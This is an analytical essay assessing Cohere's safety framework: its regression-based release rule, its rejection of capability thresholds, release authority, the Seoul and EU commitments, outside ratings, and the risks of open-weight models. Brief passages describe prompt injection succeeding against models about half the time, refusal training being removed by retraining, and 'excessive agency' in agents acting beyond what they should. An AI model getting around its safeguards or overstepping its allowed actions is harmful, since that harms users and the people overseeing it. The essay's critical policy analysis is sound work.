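| Version (invented numbers) | Safe responses | Change from previous version | Change from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 88.5% | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| 3 | 87.0% | −1.5 points | −3.0 points |
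| 4 | 85.5% | −1.5 points | −4.5 points |
| 5 | 84.0% | −1.5 points | −6.0 points |

Unsafe responses rise from 10% to 16% even though every version passes. Cohere has some protection against this because it promises to investigate and mitigate any regression it finds before release, and the plural "versions" in its rule may allow comparisons with older models. A requirement to compare each model with the best earlier result would give more protection.

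A more serious problem arises when a model gains an ability that no earlier model had. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old model and a new one both refuse 90% of requests for help with a cyberattack, but only the new model's help is good enough for the attack to work. The refusal rate is the same, so there is no regression, but the new model is far more dangerous. A test of hacking ability would reveal the difference, but the new model would score higher on it, and the rule counts only lower scores as regressions.

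Cohere doesn't try to build the most capable models, so other companies will probably encounter a dangerous new ability first, which gives Cohere some warning. But the release rule doesn't require Cohere to check whether its next model has an ability that has already caused concern elsewhere.

### Why Cohere sets no capability thresholds

Some developers prepare for new abilities by using capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger predefined safeguards or a halt when a model reaches them. Cohere describes this approach but declines to adopt it. It accepts that long-term risks deserve attention, but argues that studies of them use immature methods and often don't clearly explain how the harm would happen. On biological risk, for example, it objects that existing research covers only access to information rather than every step towards an attack, and doesn't systematically compare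 language models with other sources such as the internet.

In support, Cohere links to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024). Three of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, including Nick Frosst and Sara Hooker. They reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack:

- In the earliest, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that the models could make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they didn't check what the students could have done with the internet alone.
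- The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, randomly gave some of its 45 participants a language model as well as the internet. Their plans did not score significantly higher than those of the people who had only the internet.
- OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, and also found no statistically significant benefit.
- Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 over the internet, without full details of its method or whether the result was statistically significant.

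The paper therefore supports only part of Cohere's complaint. Three of the four studies did compare language models with the internet. The paper gives more support to Cohere's point about the other steps towards an attack. An attacker must still get materials, produce the biological agent and release it, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that linked information from a language model to success in those steps. They also recommended paying more attention to specialised biology models than to general-purpose ones like Cohere's.

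These studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show that newer models are safe. They also had so few participants that they could have missed a real effect. Peppin and colleagues called biological harm "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but wrote that dismissing it "would be irresponsible" and urged continual assessment of new generations of AI. Cohere repeated their doubts about the evidence but didn't commit to such assessments. Version 1.0 of its framework doesn't require a test for biological risk before release.

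The paper criticises thresholds based on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model, because small models sometimes match larger ones. Capability thresholds avoid this problem by measuring what the model can do.

Cohere is right that a threshold is only as good as the test used to apply it. A poor test could lead a company to halt a harmless model or trust a dangerous one. But a company can set a threshold without predicting when a model will reach it. For example, it could decide now what to do if a model were able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and improve the test as the science develops. Uncertainty about future models favors making such a plan.

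### Who approves a release

Cohere says its chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe, secure and ready for customers. The chief scientist relies on the final tests and doesn't need approval from the board or an outside reviewer. Cohere doesn't say whether the chief scientist may release a model that fails the regression rule.

Phil Blunsom left the post in August 2025 to become chief technology officer, and a year later Cohere listed no successor on its executive team, so it is unclear who has held this power since. Blunsom may have kept it in his new job, which would have been the simplest arrangement, or it may have passed to Joelle Pineau, who leads research. If Cohere has not reassigned the authority, it presumably returns to Aidan Gomez, who delegated it. All three have a stake in releasing new models, so a second reviewer would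 be useful whoever decides.

Cohere promised to update the framework but does not appear to have published a second version. In August 2026 it still listed the framework among its legal terms and policies, with a separate entry for its "AI Governance Approach". The separate entries suggest that the governance approach supplements the framework rather than replacing it. Cohere published a post on the governance approach, *Building trust in AI*, on 10 December 2025, and summarised it as an account of the frameworks, practices and policies that guide how people develop and use its models. When the merger with Aleph Alpha closes, Samuel Weinbach will become chief research officer, adding another person who might make the release decision.

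## How the framework compares with Cohere's commitments and later evidence

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, Cohere and 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to set thresholds for severe risk. The framework Cohere published nine months later has no such thresholds. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Aidan Gomez said it was essential to consider all possible risks while giving priority to the most likely ones. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them risks only damage to its reputation.

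### What Cohere promised in Seoul

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Cohere published its framework on the second day.

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it. They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, monitor how close a model was to crossing a threshold, and describe what they would do if it crossed one. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't bring the risk back below the threshold.

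| Promise | What the Cohere framework contains | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on severe risks by the Paris summit | Published on time, but mostly about everyday business risks | Partly |
| Assess risks before release, considering abilities and context | Ratings of likelihood and severity, and tests before launch | Largely |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | No such thresholds, only reasons for rejecting capability thresholds | No |
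| Halt development or deployment if safeguards can't keep risk below the thresholds | A promise to fix regressions before release, but no rule on severe risk | No |
| Assign roles and responsibilities | Final authority for the chief scientist, a post with no publicly listed holder | Partly |
| Explain how outsiders take part | Named red-teaming partners, outside penetration tests, and two organisations that reviewed the framework | Largely |

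Under the Seoul commitments, companies could base a threshold on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed it. Cohere's complaint that the science of measuring dangerous abilities is immature therefore doesn't explain why it has no thresholds for severe risk. For example, it could have ruled out offering a model for public download if outside testers got working malware from it.

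The nearest thing Cohere has is its rule against significant regressions, which doesn't identify any level of risk as intolerable.

Cohere called its document a *Frontier Model Framework* and published it as part of its Seoul commitments. *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (2025) also lists Cohere's signing of the commitments as part of its "track record" in responsible AI. That makes it hard for Cohere to argue that the commitments don't cover its models, although they apply only to frontier AI and Gomez says Cohere isn't trying to compete at the very frontier. The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

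The signatories also agreed that their approaches could change as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. Cohere did explain why it rejects capability thresholds, but this flexibility concerns how a company fulfils the commitments and is hard to read as permission to leave thresholds out.

### The two EU codes

Cohere has also signed two European codes of practice. Both are voluntary, but they help companies show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Cohere announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the code for general-purpose AI models, and confirmed a year later that it had signed it (Cohere, 2026).

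Two of that code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of general-purpose models, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Cohere therefore has to document its models and maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", a legal category that covers risks from the most advanced models, according to the European Commission (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

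The safety chapter covers much of what Cohere left out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the chapter's main requirements. A company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. Its safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, including by retraining the model, and it must reassess its framework at least every 12 months once the model is on the market. Version 1.0 of Cohere's framework has no such tiers and no review date.

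It is less clear whether the chapter applies to Cohere. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Cohere did not say in either announcement whether any of its models qualifies. If none does, signing the code added no duties on severe risk. If one does, version 1.0 would not be enough on its own, although Cohere could meet the remaining requirements in a separate document. METR warns against treating a gap in a published policy as proof of a breach. The answer has had practical consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

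The second code, which Cohere signed in July 2026, covers the marking of AI-generated content. Cohere signed the section for providers, who must make it possible to recognise what their systems produce. This fits another Seoul promise, to help people tell whether audio or images come from AI. The marks give limited protection because people can remove or forge them by fairly simple means, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found when they reviewed technical safeguards in *International AI Safety Report*. The code has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

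### How outsiders assess the framework

Like Cohere, many other companies fell short of the Seoul commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, found in February 2025 that ten of the 16 original signatories had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. It gave no company more than a B-minus, though its announcement doesn't include Cohere's grade.

METR compared twelve published policies in December 2025 and looked for nine common elements. Cohere's has four: protection for the model's parameters, safeguards for models in use, accountability, and a plan to update the policy. It lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities, and a timetable for testing. Cohere's policy has the fewest of the nine elements and is the only one without a halting condition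 of either kind. METR presents the comparison as a description, not a rating. METR was perhaps strict about the timetable, because Cohere promises a final evaluation shortly before launch.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, did score the same twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. The four groups of criteria count equally towards the total.

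| Group of criteria | Cohere | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Reducing risks | 12% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Cohere came last, just behind the South Korean company Naver at 10% and the American start-up Magic at 11%. It scored zero for how it tests models for dangerous abilities. But it scored higher than any other company on one criterion, with 75% for prioritizing harms by likelihood and severity. Stelling and colleagues praised it for naming the person with authority over risk and for sharing information with outsiders.

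The exact ranking means little, because scoring involved judgement and a gap of two or three points at the bottom could easily have been reversed. The researchers also looked only at the frameworks, so Cohere got no credit for the safety results it published for Command A, and a company with good safety practices but a sparse framework would score badly. Even the best company scored only about a third of the available marks.

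The scoring also counts one disagreement several times. A company that rejects thresholds for catastrophic risk loses marks for lacking the thresholds, safeguards tied to them and a plan to halt. Cohere's low total therefore partly reflects its disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework is for.

The governance score is harder to excuse. Stelling and colleagues found no board or management committee for risk, no internal audit and no procedure for employees to raise concerns. A company can want these safeguards even if it doesn't believe that AI might help someone build a biological weapon. Banks, which are among Cohere's main customers, routinely have them for ordinary financial risk.

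### Business customers and open-weight models

Cohere's defence is that its models reach people through businesses. In the framework, Cohere argues that risk depends on how customers deploy a model, who can use it and what data it can reach, so a public chatbot needs different safeguards. A bank knows which employees can use its systems, can record what they do and can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. The Seoul signatories accepted similar reasoning when they agreed that risk assessments should consider context. The argument is a good reason to expect a bank's internal assistant to produce less malware than a free public chatbot.

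The defence fails for models that Cohere releases to everyone. Cohere advertises Command A+ on its website as its "fastest, most powerful language model yet" and as "available open-source". On that description, Command A+ is an open-weight model, so anyone can use it without being a customer or working for one.

Two of Cohere's four example ratings, those for malware and child sexual abuse material, are "low in enterprise contexts" only because of employers' controls. Someone running Command A+ on a rented server has no employer to impose those controls. The ratings may still be right for a bank, but they don't predict what this person will do. Cohere's ratings for biased résumé summaries and insecure code are more reliable, because those harms come from ordinary use, without anyone breaking a rule.

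Most of Cohere's other safeguards also weaken once the parameters are public. People can then run the model without an account, so Cohere can't stop them by closing one. Safety Modes work through a written instruction, which these users can delete. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against casual misuse, but a determined user can retrain the model to comply. A licence can forbid all this, but it only deters people who respect it or fear a lawsuit.

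Bengio and colleagues report that people can use and modify open-weight models without the developer's oversight, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This finding shows that a harm Cohere considers unlikely inside companies can become common when a suitable model is free to download. It is not evidence about Command A+ itself, which is a language model.

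Cohere still has a reasonable case for open release. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model closely, and a government that wants sovereign AI can keep running it whatever happens to Cohere. Other developers also publish open-weight models. If those are more capable than Command A+, withholding it would deprive criminals of very little.

That last argument depends on how Command A+ compares with its rivals in what it can do once someone has removed their refusals, and Cohere's framework doesn't require that comparison. People can train away the refusals of an openly released model, so its refusal rate isn't very informative and tests of its underlying abilities become more important.

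For example, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. They also put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap hasn't widened, some open-weight models in 2026 have roughly the abilities that worried those developers in 2025. Command A+ may not be one of them, but Cohere's release rule wouldn't show whether it is.

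### Risks that Cohere's tests leave out

Cohere's release tests leave out AI autonomy and biological weapons because they cover only risks that Cohere can already observe or measure. The three developers that strengthened their safeguards in 2025 handled the same kind of uncertainty differently. They acted on a danger that their tests hadn't confirmed but couldn't rule out.

Parts of the framework do bear on autonomy. Cohere lists "excessive agency", giving a system more freedom to act than it should have, among the risks of deployment. Its safeguards include isolating systems to prevent unintended network connections, though in a private deployment Cohere can't check whether the isolation holds. Cohere also guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts still succeed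 about half the time against major developers' models, so an agent with wide access could do harm on an outsider's instructions.

Public evidence does not show how well Cohere's models could break into computer systems. The safety results for Command A discussed earlier cover harmful answers, refusals and bias, but not hacking ability. Cohere's models are probably less capable than the leading ones, but how much less is unknown. The size of the gap matters because Cohere sells agents that act inside customers' networks.

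Waiting for evidence works best when the first cases do limited harm and developers have time to respond. Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from a first failure. They also note that Cohere doesn't say what would make it reconsider the risks it excludes. In version 1.0, Cohere promises updates as best practices develop but doesn't name any finding that would trigger one.

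### The purchase of AISLE

Cohere has responded to cyber risk by buying AISLE, whose autonomous systems find and repair previously unknown flaws in critical software. It proposed the acquisition on 15 October 2026 and announced on 13 November that the purchase was complete and that the team behind cubic, a tool that uses AI to review code, was also joining.

Jaya Baloo's two co-founders also took senior jobs at Cohere. Ondrej Vlcek leads a new business called Cohere Cyber. Stanislav Fort became vice-president for AI security. He leads research in that area and also joins the core work of developing and training Cohere's models. Cohere plans a large long-term investment in Prague, which will be its centre for AI cybersecurity.

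The purchase fits Cohere's preference for working on present dangers. Software flaws are measurable, customers will pay to have them fixed, and faster repairs protect even people who have never used a Cohere product. The purchase also puts an experienced security researcher close to model training, where he could push for better tests of what the models can do.

But finding an unknown flaw is also the first step in exploiting it. If AISLE's methods improve Cohere's models, those models could become more useful to attackers as well as defenders, and the release rule would not block their release on those grounds.
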